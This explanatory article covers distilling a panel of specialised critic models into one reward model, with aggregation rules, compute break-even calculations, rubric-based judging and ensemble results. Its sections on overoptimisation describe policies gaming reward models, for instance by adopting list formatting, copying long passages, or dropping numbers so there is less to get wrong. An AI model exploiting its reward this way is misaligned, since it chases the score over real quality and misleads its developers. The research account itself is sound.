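# Distilling a Panel of Specialised Critic Models into One Reward Model: What It Saves and What It Loses

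## What does it mean to distil several critics into one reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. AI developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers from a language model. Some developers instead use a group of critic models, each judging one quality, such as accuracy or safety, and combine their judgements into one score with a formula. Distillation trains a single reward model to reproduce that combined score and replace the group. The single model takes far less compute to run, but it may lose the critics' separate judgements and disagreements, and it may be less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

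The *policy* is the language model that writes the answers being scored. A *critic* is any model that judges an answer, whether with a number, a yes/no verdict or written reasoning, so a reward model is one kind of critic. A *specialised critic* judges answers on a single quality or criterion, or in a single domain. A *panel* is a set of specialised critics whose judgements developers combine.

### How developers train and use a reward model

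Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model as the *backbone* and add a *head*, a small output layer that turns the backbone's final internal state into one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then connects the numbers to the choices. For a prompt *x* and answers *y₁* and *y₂* with scores *r*, the probability that an annotator prefers *y₁* is

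$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding five points to every answer's score changes nothing. This is harmless with one reward model but awkward with several.

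The annotators can also be language models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model compares pairs of answers against written principles. Lambert traces today's widespread use of AI feedback to this method. Training one model on another's judgements is therefore an established practice, and distilling a panel extends it to several judges.

A finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The usual objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

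$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. In the other use, *best-of-n*, the policy generates *n* answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

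Both uses involve searching for high scores, which also finds the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in reinforcement learning, the learned reward typically keeps climbing while true quality improves for a while and then often declines. This is called *overoptimisation*, and it is one reason developers consult more than one critic.

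### Seed ensembles and panels

Researchers use the word "ensemble" for two arrangements that behave differently. In a *seed ensemble*, several reward models make the same kind of judgement and differ only through chance. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with the same data and settings, varying only the random seed, which determines the head's starting values and the order of the data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) also varies the data by randomly giving each comparison a weight of two or zero for each member, so that each learns from a different subset of roughly half the comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models per task and model size.

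When members of a seed ensemble give an answer different scores, at least one of them is wrong, and averaging lets some of the errors cancel. If each member's error has variance *v* and the errors are independent, the average of *k* members has an error variance of *v*/*k*. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is ρ*v* + (1 − ρ)*v*/*k*, which never falls below ρ*v* however many members the developer adds. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five members still has 60% of a single member's error variance. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained network tend to overrate the same answers, so some correlation is likely in practice.

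If an answer gives correct instructions for something dangerous, a panel's accuracy critic can score it 0.9 and its safety critic 0.0, and both can be right. Averaging has no noise to remove in this case, and it lets a 0.1 gain in accuracy make up for a 0.1 loss in safety. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a question of values or policy, which better-trained critics would not settle.

Disagreement among specialised critics also means something different from disagreement among models trained for the same task. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, explain how the spread of predictions in a same-task ensemble can be used to estimate *knowledge uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Specialised critics' scores differ mostly because the answer is good in one respect and bad in another.

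For the purposes of aggregation, a single model can serve as a panel if its scores measure different things. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used one language model as the judge and gave it a *rubric*, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria, for each prompt. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. *MINT* (2026) also uses one frozen model to score two qualities, and instructs it not to let either influence the other.

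Some arrangements fall in between. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had different language models score answers against the same rubric. The judges all had the same task, as in a seed ensemble, but they differed in far more than a seed. A plain average of their scores did not beat the best single judge. Scoring did beat every single judge on both benchmarks when confident judges got more weight and answers with strong disagreement were left out of the training update. A likely explanation is that equal weights suit members of similar quality, which a seed ensemble has but a mixed set of judges may not.

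### Three ways to combine the scores

An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the critics' scores *s₁*, …, *sₖ* into one. Coste and colleagues compared three rules on seed ensembles, and all three can be applied to panels:

$$\text{mean: } \bar{s} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \qquad\quad \text{minimum: } \min_i s_i$$

$$\text{mean minus variance: } \bar{s} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(s_i - \bar{s}\right)^2$$

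The weight λ sets how heavily the rule penalises spread among the critics' scores. For example, suppose three critics score accuracy, helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1. Answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.0 for safety, while answer B scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.60 | B |
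| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.42 | 0.60 | B |

A's scores differ from their mean by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the variance is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3 = 0.18, and the penalty lowers A from 0.60 to 0.42. B's scores are all the same, so it gets no penalty.

The minimum gives each critic something close to a veto. It has no weight to tune, but it ignores every score except the lowest, so an answer with 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 would do no better than B. The variance penalty lies between the other two rules, at a point that depends on λ. If B scored 0.5 throughout, it would still beat A by 0.50 to 0.42 with λ = 1, but with λ = 0.5 the unsafe answer, A, would win with 0.51. Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments, but they used the penalty to guard against unreliable reward models. On a panel it penalises uneven answers, and a λ tuned for one purpose may not suit the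 other.

All of this assumes that the critics share a scale, but they often don't. Under Bradley-Terry training, each reward model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a minimum or a median is then meaningless, since the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The constants don't affect how the mean ranks answers to the same prompt, because they shift every answer's mean equally. The variance penalty also depends on the scale. If the three critics scored from 0 to 10, A would have a mean of 6 and a variance of 18, so λ = 1 would give A a score of −12 and B a score of 6. The ranking stays the same in this case, but the penalty becomes ten times as large relative to the mean.

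Developers can also let a model decide how to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, which performed better than their fixed weighted sum. But with this method, nobody can inspect how the criteria are weighed against each other.

### The steps of distillation

Distillation trains one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another model or set of models, the *teacher*. Here the teacher is the panel together with its aggregation rule. The procedure is as follows.

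1. Collect prompts and answers. The answers usually come from the policy, or from models like it.
2. Score every answer with every critic.
3. Apply the aggregation rule, which leaves one target number per answer.
4. Train the student to predict the target from the prompt and the answer alone.
5. Use the student alone, in reinforcement learning or best-of-n. The critics have no further part.

For the training step, a simple choice is to minimise the squared gap between the student's score and the target *g*:

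$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(r_{\text{student}}(x_j,y_j) - g_j\big)^2$$

Another choice is to turn the targets into pairs, label the higher-scoring answer as chosen, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. This discards the size of the gap between the two scores. It also makes the aggregation rule's effect easy to see, since the mean would give no label for the pair A and B, while the minimum would label B as chosen.

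*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes an example, Weaver, which combines the scores of many verifiers (models that check whether an answer is correct) into one estimated probability of correctness. A student model with 400 million parameters learns to predict that probability from the question and answer, and can then score answers without the verifiers. Because the verifiers all judge correctness, they are closer to a seed ensemble than to a panel of specialised critics, but the distillation steps are the same.

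A training target can contain more than one number. In *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images against their prompts, the teacher writes out its reasoning and then produces a probability for each possible score. The student learns to output the same probabilities without writing out any reasoning.

This procedure can lose information at two places, one of which is the aggregation. Under the mean, A and B both enter the training data as 0.6, and no student model can infer from that number which of them had the safety problem. Malinin and colleagues make a corresponding point about seed ensembles. A student that learns only the average prediction loses the members' diversity, and therefore the estimate of knowledge uncertainty. Even rubric methods, which score each criterion separately, usually combine the scores in the end. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) criticises ordinary reward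 models for collapsing several dimensions of quality into one opaque number, but it also pools the scores from its own rubrics, drawn up from several roles, into one. Developers can postpone the aggregation by giving one backbone several heads, as *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) does for the members of an ensemble.

The other losses come from the student's imperfect imitation of its teachers. The student is often smaller than they are, it has seen only a finite set of scored answers, and it may have to judge in one step what took a teacher a page of reasoning. More data or a larger student reduces these errors, but not the losses from aggregation.

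### Fidelity, correctness and usefulness

*Fidelity* is how closely the student's judgements agree with the teacher's, while *correctness* is how closely they agree with the truth, or with the human judgements used in its place. A student with perfect fidelity to a panel repeats all of the panel's mistakes. A student can also be correct where it disagrees with the panel, perhaps because it has averaged away some of the noise in the panel's labels.

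*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a result in that direction. On most of seven benchmarks, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat an ensemble of the language models that had helped annotate its training data. But people had also guided the annotation, so the training data contained information that the ensemble lacked, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

An accurate reward model can still be a poor one to train with. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *accuracy* as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the true order. (The same formula measures fidelity if the panel's order replaces the true one.) *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and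 still score the policy's typical answers almost alike. Reinforcement learning then gets very little signal about which answers to favour. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this lower bound ten times longer. It also shows that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, so a score for the reward model alone cannot establish whether it will train a given policy efficiently.

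The aggregation rule affects this too. Suppose a policy writes only answers like A and B, equally often. A student that reproduces the mean exactly scores both 0.6, so the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing about which to write. A student that reproduces the minimum scores A 0.0 and B 0.6, so the variance is 0.09 and the policy moves towards B. Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 selects the same winner as a gap of 0.6.

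## Why is it expensive to run several critics, and when does distilling pay for itself?

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model uses each of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with *P* parameters therefore needs roughly 2*P* operations per token, plus some extra work on long texts that this estimate ignores. If *k* critics judge *A* answers, and critic *i* has *Pᵢ* parameters, reads *Rᵢ* tokens per answer and writes *Wᵢ*, the total is

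$$C_{\text{panel}} = A \sum_{i=1}^{k} 2P_i\,(R_i + W_i)$$

Reinforcement learning makes *A* large because the policy generates several answers to each of many prompts at every step. Best-of-*n* multiplies *A* by *n* for every user request, for as long as the service runs. The sum over critics takes a lot of compute because each critic processes the same prompt and answer from scratch. With a rubric, the judge can end up processing them once per criterion, since many developers send each criterion as a separate call.

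Running several critics also takes more memory. At two bytes per parameter, a critic with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so five take up 70. That nearly fills an 80-gigabyte GPU (the type of chip that runs these models), and the policy needs space too. A panel made of one model with five different instructions needs only one copy in memory, like the shared backbone of a multi-head reward model, but the instructed model still has to process each input five times.

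### Reading once and writing out reasons

A GPU can process a model's input tokens in parallel because they are all available in advance. The model has to generate its output one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before, and the GPU fetches all the parameters from memory again for each token.

An Nvidia A100 GPU is rated at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and can fetch about 2 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. A 7-billion-parameter critic needs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations to read 1,000 tokens, which takes a little under 0.05 seconds at that speed. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning takes half as many operations, but the GPU has to fetch the model's 14 gigabytes of weights for each token. Those fetches take about 3.5 seconds, some 75 times as long as the reading. A server can write critiques of many answers at once and share each fetch among them, which greatly reduces the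 GPU time per critique, but a critic still has to write its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language-model judges that explain their verdicts with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. One decision model, Jev, made about 5,000 judgements for $0.063 in 29 seconds. For the same judgements, three language-model judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 859 to 6,298 seconds. The models also differ in size and vendor pricing, so writing explanations doesn't account for the whole gap. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language-model judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another four. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller gap in time, where a judge that generates text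 took 10.7 times as long as a small classifier.

It's not clear that having a judge write a critique produces better rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies on rewards from judges that gave a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone. Counting ties, giving the verdict before the critique had the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other two formats had the best in three each. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A critique that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it, so a developer could presumably use the verdict-first instructions, stop the judge after the verdict, and save the compute needed to write the critique.

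### What parallel critics save

If five critics judge an answer at the same time on five GPUs, the developer waits only for the slowest one but still pays for the computation of all five.

*EvoRubrics* (2026), a method that trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, shows how cost and running time can differ. It makes four times as many judge calls as the ordinary training it was compared with, all of which must be paid for, but takes only 78% more time, partly because the calls run concurrently.

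Developers can also avoid some of the waiting by running the reward model alongside other work. *SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents that operate computers, and most of its training overhead beyond running the agent and its environment is time spent waiting for the reward model. It therefore overlaps the judging with the agents' activity. This too leaves the amount of computation unchanged.

### A worked break-even

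Suppose a reinforcement learning run scores 1,024 answers per step for 500 steps, or 512,000 in total. Five 7-billion-parameter critics each read 1,000 tokens per answer and return a number without generating text. The developer could have the panel score 50,000 answers in advance and train a 7-billion-parameter student on those scores.

| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| One critic reads one answer (2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1,000) | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
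| Five critics read one answer | 7.0 × 10¹³ |
| Five critics score the whole run | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five critics score 50,000 answers for distillation | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| The student trains on them once | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| The student scores one answer | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

A training pass takes about three times as much computation as a reading, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Distillation therefore takes 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in advance. Each answer scored by the student instead of the panel saves 7.0 × 10¹³ − 1.4 × 10¹³ = 5.6 × 10¹³ operations, so distillation breaks even after 100,000 answers, which the run reaches in step 98 of 500. If the student scores every answer in the run, scoring and distillation together take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 36% of what the panel would have needed.

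The numbers simplify when the student is the same size as each critic and reads the same text. If the panel labels *N* answers and the student trains on them *E* times, the break-even point is

$$n^{*} = N\,\frac{k + 3E}{k - 1}$$

With five critics and one training pass, the break-even point is 2*N*, or 100,000 answers. With two critics it rises to 5*N*, or 250,000, because the student saves only one reading per answer. With ten critics it falls to about 72,000, but it can never go below *N*, because the panel has to score the training answers first. With five critics and three training passes, it is 175,000.

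A smaller student helps more in a long run than in a short one. A student with 400 million parameters, like the one that replaced Weaver's verifiers, would need about a ninetieth of the panel's computation per answer. But the panel would still have to label the training data, so the break-even point would only fall to about 52,000 answers.

Developers can avoid most of the labelling cost by using the panel to score answers at the start of the run. The first 49 steps produce just over 50,000 scored answers. The run needed these scores anyway, so the only extra cost is training the student, which the student recovers after another 37,500 answers. However, the student learns only from answers the policy wrote early in its training and has to score the later ones.

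The calculation leaves out several costs:

- **Building the critics.** Each specialised critic needs its own training data, or at least tested instructions. The developer pays for this whether or not distillation follows, so it doesn't move the break-even point. It does count against the whole approach if the alternative is to train one reward model directly on human preferences.
- **Repeated relabelling.** If the policy's answers drift away from the ones the student learned from, the panel may have to score new ones. Each round of 50,000 labels and one training pass uses up the savings from 100,000 answers. Over the whole run the student can save at most 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, so five rounds would consume almost all of it and a sixth would make distillation the dearer option.
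- **Failed students.** A developer can reuse the labels for another attempt, so a failure costs one more training pass, or the savings from 37,500 answers. Testing each student against the panel on fresh answers adds a little more.
- **People's time and worse policies.** Somebody has to build and check the student, and any harm from its errors to the policy doesn't appear in a count of operations.

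The calculation also assumes that the critics score answers without writing out their reasoning. If the panel writes its reasoning and the student doesn't, distillation saves much more time per answer than one would estimate from the number of operations, so it breaks even sooner.

### What judging costs in rubric-based training

Most of the recent measurements come from training with rubrics, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO rewards each answer according to how it compares with the rest of its group. A judge therefore has to score every answer.

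Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give the most detailed breakdown of training time. Their policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged every answer on every criterion in a separate call. Medical questions required 7,716 calls per step, or about 30 per answer. The median step took 2,274 seconds, of which judging took 1,451, writing the answers 460, and updating the policy's weights 107. Judging took a similar share of the time on science questions, 1,520 of 2,381 seconds.

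The judge in these runs had its reasoning switched off and wrote about six tokens per call, so generating output can't account for much of the delay. The calls add up to 11.1 million input tokens per step by the paper's estimate, or about 43,000 per answer, mostly the same prompt and answer repeated. The system also ran only eight calls at a time. More parallel calls would have shortened the step, but API providers limit how fast customers can send requests. These limits blocked 739 attempts in one medical step examined in the paper.

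Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, also found that judge calls "dominate wall-clock time", even though they put the whole rubric into one call and ran 32 judge processes in parallel. Each step required 2,048 calls, one per answer. One call per criterion would have required between 10,000 and 20,000. To save compute on judging, they used a 120-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics once, before training, and a 20-billion-parameter model to apply them at every step.

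Judge calls can still cost little. With *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric judging (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a 50-step training run cost about $12 in judge calls. Each step had 256 answers, with an average of 7.44 criteria per answer, so the $12 covered about 95,000 verdicts and came to roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

| Training run | Answers per step | Criteria per answer | Judge calls per step |
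|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdani and colleagues, medical questions | 256 | about 30 | 7,716 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | 2,048 | 5 to 10 | 2,048 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, *Autorubric* | 256 | 7.44 on average | about 1,900 |

The $12 run scored 12,800 answers. Labelling 50,000 answers to train a student would have cost about four times as much as judging the entire run, so distillation would not have saved money. At the same price, judging the 512,000 answers in the worked example would cost about $480, which is less than most companies pay an engineer for a day or two. Distillation makes more financial sense when the judge is more expensive, when many runs can share one student, or when a best-of-n service scores answers indefinitely. In training, the time saved may matter more than the money, since expensive GPUs can sit idle until the rewards arrive.

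Adding judges also multiplies the cost without necessarily improving the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework in *Autorubric* makes one call for each judge on each criterion, so three judges and seven criteria need 21 calls per answer. In their tests on chatbot conversations, repeating the same judge three or five times raised the share of exactly correct verdicts by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano. They ran each setting only once, so some of these changes may be noise.

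### Putting all the criteria in one call

When the critics are all one model applying different criteria, a developer can ask it to consider every criterion in a single call. Gunjal and colleagues call the resulting overall rating *implicit aggregation*, and they call a weighted sum of separate verdicts *explicit aggregation*. Their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and their policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, so implicit aggregation needs 16 calls per prompt, while judging each criterion separately would need about 120.

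Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation in the researchers' tests. It also beat a judge that rated answers without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its lead over explicit aggregation may not come entirely from using one call, because the researchers set the explicit version's weights by hand, such as 1.0 for an "essential" criterion and 0.3 for an "optional" one, and poor weights could explain some of the difference.

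A rubric can also make a smaller judge good enough. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with different judges, the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a rubric scored 26.7%, close to the 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Without the rubric, the small judge's policy scored 22.0%. With the rubric, judges with 14 and 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than the 7-billion one, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

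Other studies are less favourable to single calls. Zhang and colleagues had the judge give a separate verdict for each criterion and varied only whether it did so in one call or several. Using one call generally weakened both the judgements and the policies trained on them. A common explanation is the halo effect, in which a strong impression on one criterion influences the verdicts on the others. *Autorubric* uses separate calls by default for this reason.

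The savings are also smaller than the reduction in calls. In their comparison of decision models and language-model judges, Rao and Callison-Burch ran the language models with a separate call for each criterion and with the whole rubric in one call. Using one call per rubric cut the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021, but the judges still read about a third as many tokens as before, and separate calls cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. A judge with the whole rubric still has to read every criterion and write a verdict on each. The saving should be greater when the judge writes a single rating, as in implicit aggregation, or when the answers are long and the criteria short.

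Asking a judge for less output can also make the reward more stable. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that produces images of people wearing chosen clothes. A judge looked for errors and scored five aspects of each image in one call. A group of 12 images took 12 calls, compared with 24 for a method that first wrote a rubric and then applied it. The single-call method also led to better images on the paper's own measures. When the judge instead had to list every error, nearly identical images got very different counts, and the model soon started getting worse.

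A single call is a serious alternative to distillation. Suppose that one 7-billion-parameter judge in the worked example could apply all five criteria in one reading, and that the criteria added 300 tokens. It would need 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per answer, against the student's 1.4 × 10¹³. The student would then have to score about 1.3 million answers, more than two and a half runs of this size, to save as much computation as distilling the panel used. This option isn't available if the critics' skills come from separate training, because a prompt can't combine the weights of five networks.

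### Asking only the most informative criteria

Another approach is to keep the separate calls but make fewer of them. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, and many criteria don't produce any. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. Under a weighted sum, these criteria add the same amount to every answer's reward, so they don't affect the comparison. However, they are hard to identify before making the calls.

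Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from the statistics of exam questions. It assumes that answer *i* has a single underlying quality *zᵢ*, and gives each criterion *j* a difficulty *bⱼ* and a discrimination *aⱼ*, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The probability that the answer meets the criterion is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

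where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small neural network predicts *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The expected value of a verdict is then its Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity:

$$I_j(z_i) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)^2}{P_{ij}(1 - P_{ij})}$$

Here φ is the normal bell curve. With *a* = 1, a criterion that an answer has an even chance of meeting carries information of 0.64. If the answer's quality is two units above the criterion's difficulty, the answer passes about 98% of the time and the information falls to 0.13. The procedure estimates the quality of every answer in the group, adds up each remaining criterion's information over the group, and runs the judge on the criterion with the highest total. It then updates the estimates with the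 new verdicts and repeats these steps until it reaches its limit on the number of criteria. The reward is the quality that best explains the verdicts, given a prior that most answers are near average.

Judging half the criteria this way cut the judge calls per step from 7,685 to 3,916 on medical questions and from 6,895 to 3,515 on science questions. Judging took about half as long, and the whole step was 24% shorter on medical questions and 29% shorter on science questions. Averaged over four datasets, the trained policy's score was within 0.1 points of that of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged, which met 73.4% of the criteria. When ordinary GRPO used a random half of the criteria, its score fell by 2.3 points.

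However, the shorter procedure scored lower than RRT with full judging, which reached 74.6%. Halving the calls therefore lost nearly all of the improvement from the new reward, while judging 80% of the criteria kept most of it. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret. In a separate test, Yazdani and colleagues measured what share of the criteria the method could skip before the correlation between its training signal and the full one fell below 95%. It could skip 21% on average, compared with 10% for random selection.

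The main limitation for a panel is that the method assumes a single underlying quality. That assumption suits a rubric whose criteria all test whether a medical answer is good, but accuracy and safety can conflict, as they did in the answer with correct instructions for something dangerous. A safety criterion that nearly every answer passes would also carry little information under this model, so the procedure would tend to skip it. A developer who wants to catch the rare failure would have to exempt that criterion from the selection and pay for its verdict on every answer.

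## What do several critics do better than one reward model?

Most early evidence for using several reward models comes from seed ensembles, which can improve on a single reward model only by cancelling some of its errors. A panel of specialised critics can also measure qualities that a single critic doesn't, so results for one arrangement may not apply to the other.

### Seed ensembles and overoptimisation

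To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and asking people would cost too much. Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth. They had it label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts and trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The team then used the small models, separately and together, to improve the answers of a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the experiments once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators disagree about that often.

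The best-of-n experiments chose from as many as 12,500 answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the answers the ensemble picked had gold scores about 30% higher than those picked by an average single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. True quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty. It declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates an answer can still pull the average up.

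The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. It's easier to interpret how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single reward model's. In the noisy experiment with 44-million-parameter models, this happened for about 58% of prompts under all three rules, so overoptimisation had not yet made the mean perform much worse.

The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table shows the ensemble's win rates against single reward models at two other sizes, with noisy labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

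| Reward model size | Use | Mean | Mean minus variance (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Ensembles still needed a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Without it, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance between its scores reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but didn't stop it. Adding a small drift penalty, with a weight β of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which held the policy back so much that its answers were clearly worse.

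A developer who wanted to use only the most robust of the five reward models could not have identified it by its loss on held-out data, the usual test. The model with the worst loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while some with better losses did. Most of the benefit of combining models came from the first few. Four did noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little.

### Errors that every member shares

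The five reward models in these experiments started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the shared pretraining matters, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They compared five-model ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed with ones whose members also differed in the pretraining seed. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the best-of-n answer beat an ordinary answer from the policy.

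| Task (3-billion-parameter reward models, mean rule) | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, n = 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Answers from an assistant, n = 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On the summaries, varying the pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's advantage over a single reward model. It helped less on the assistant's answers, and when a separate language model judged those answers, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not statistically significant. The mean did as well as or better than the minimum in all four of these ensembles, whereas the more cautious rules did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Cautious rules probably matter more when the individual reward models are poor. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, cautious rules did slightly better on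 summaries when the reward models were small.

Comparing how reward models score each other's choices helps explain why pretraining matters. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models gave those picks an average of 2.63 if they had the same pretraining and 2.35 if they had different pretraining. So about a tenth of the apparent improvement disappeared when the scoring model had the same pretraining, and about a quarter when it had different pretraining. Reward models that share one backbone and differ only in their heads have even more in common.

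Varying the pretraining did not remove every shared error. With the smallest reward models, weakening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger judge's score for the policy's summaries, even though it should have given the policy more room to improve them. The score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 with the more varied ensemble and from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, so the ensemble only reduced the decline.

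Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the trained policies wrote. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became short and dropped many of their numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so taking the average or minimum of their scores could not prevent them. The researchers attribute this to the policy moving far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

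### Critics that judge different qualities

A panel of specialised critics can do better than its best member even if no errors cancel. Suppose people's ratings depend equally on accuracy and brevity, and the two are unrelated. A perfect accuracy critic explains half the variance in the ratings. Adding a hundred more accuracy critics would not increase that share, but adding one perfect brevity critic would raise it to 100%.

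Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested a panel of this kind in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Ten language-model judges, each with its own instructions, scored answers for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness and harmlessness. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with answers to measure how much of the variance in a set of preference ratings each method explained.

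| Method | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of a separate fitted curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

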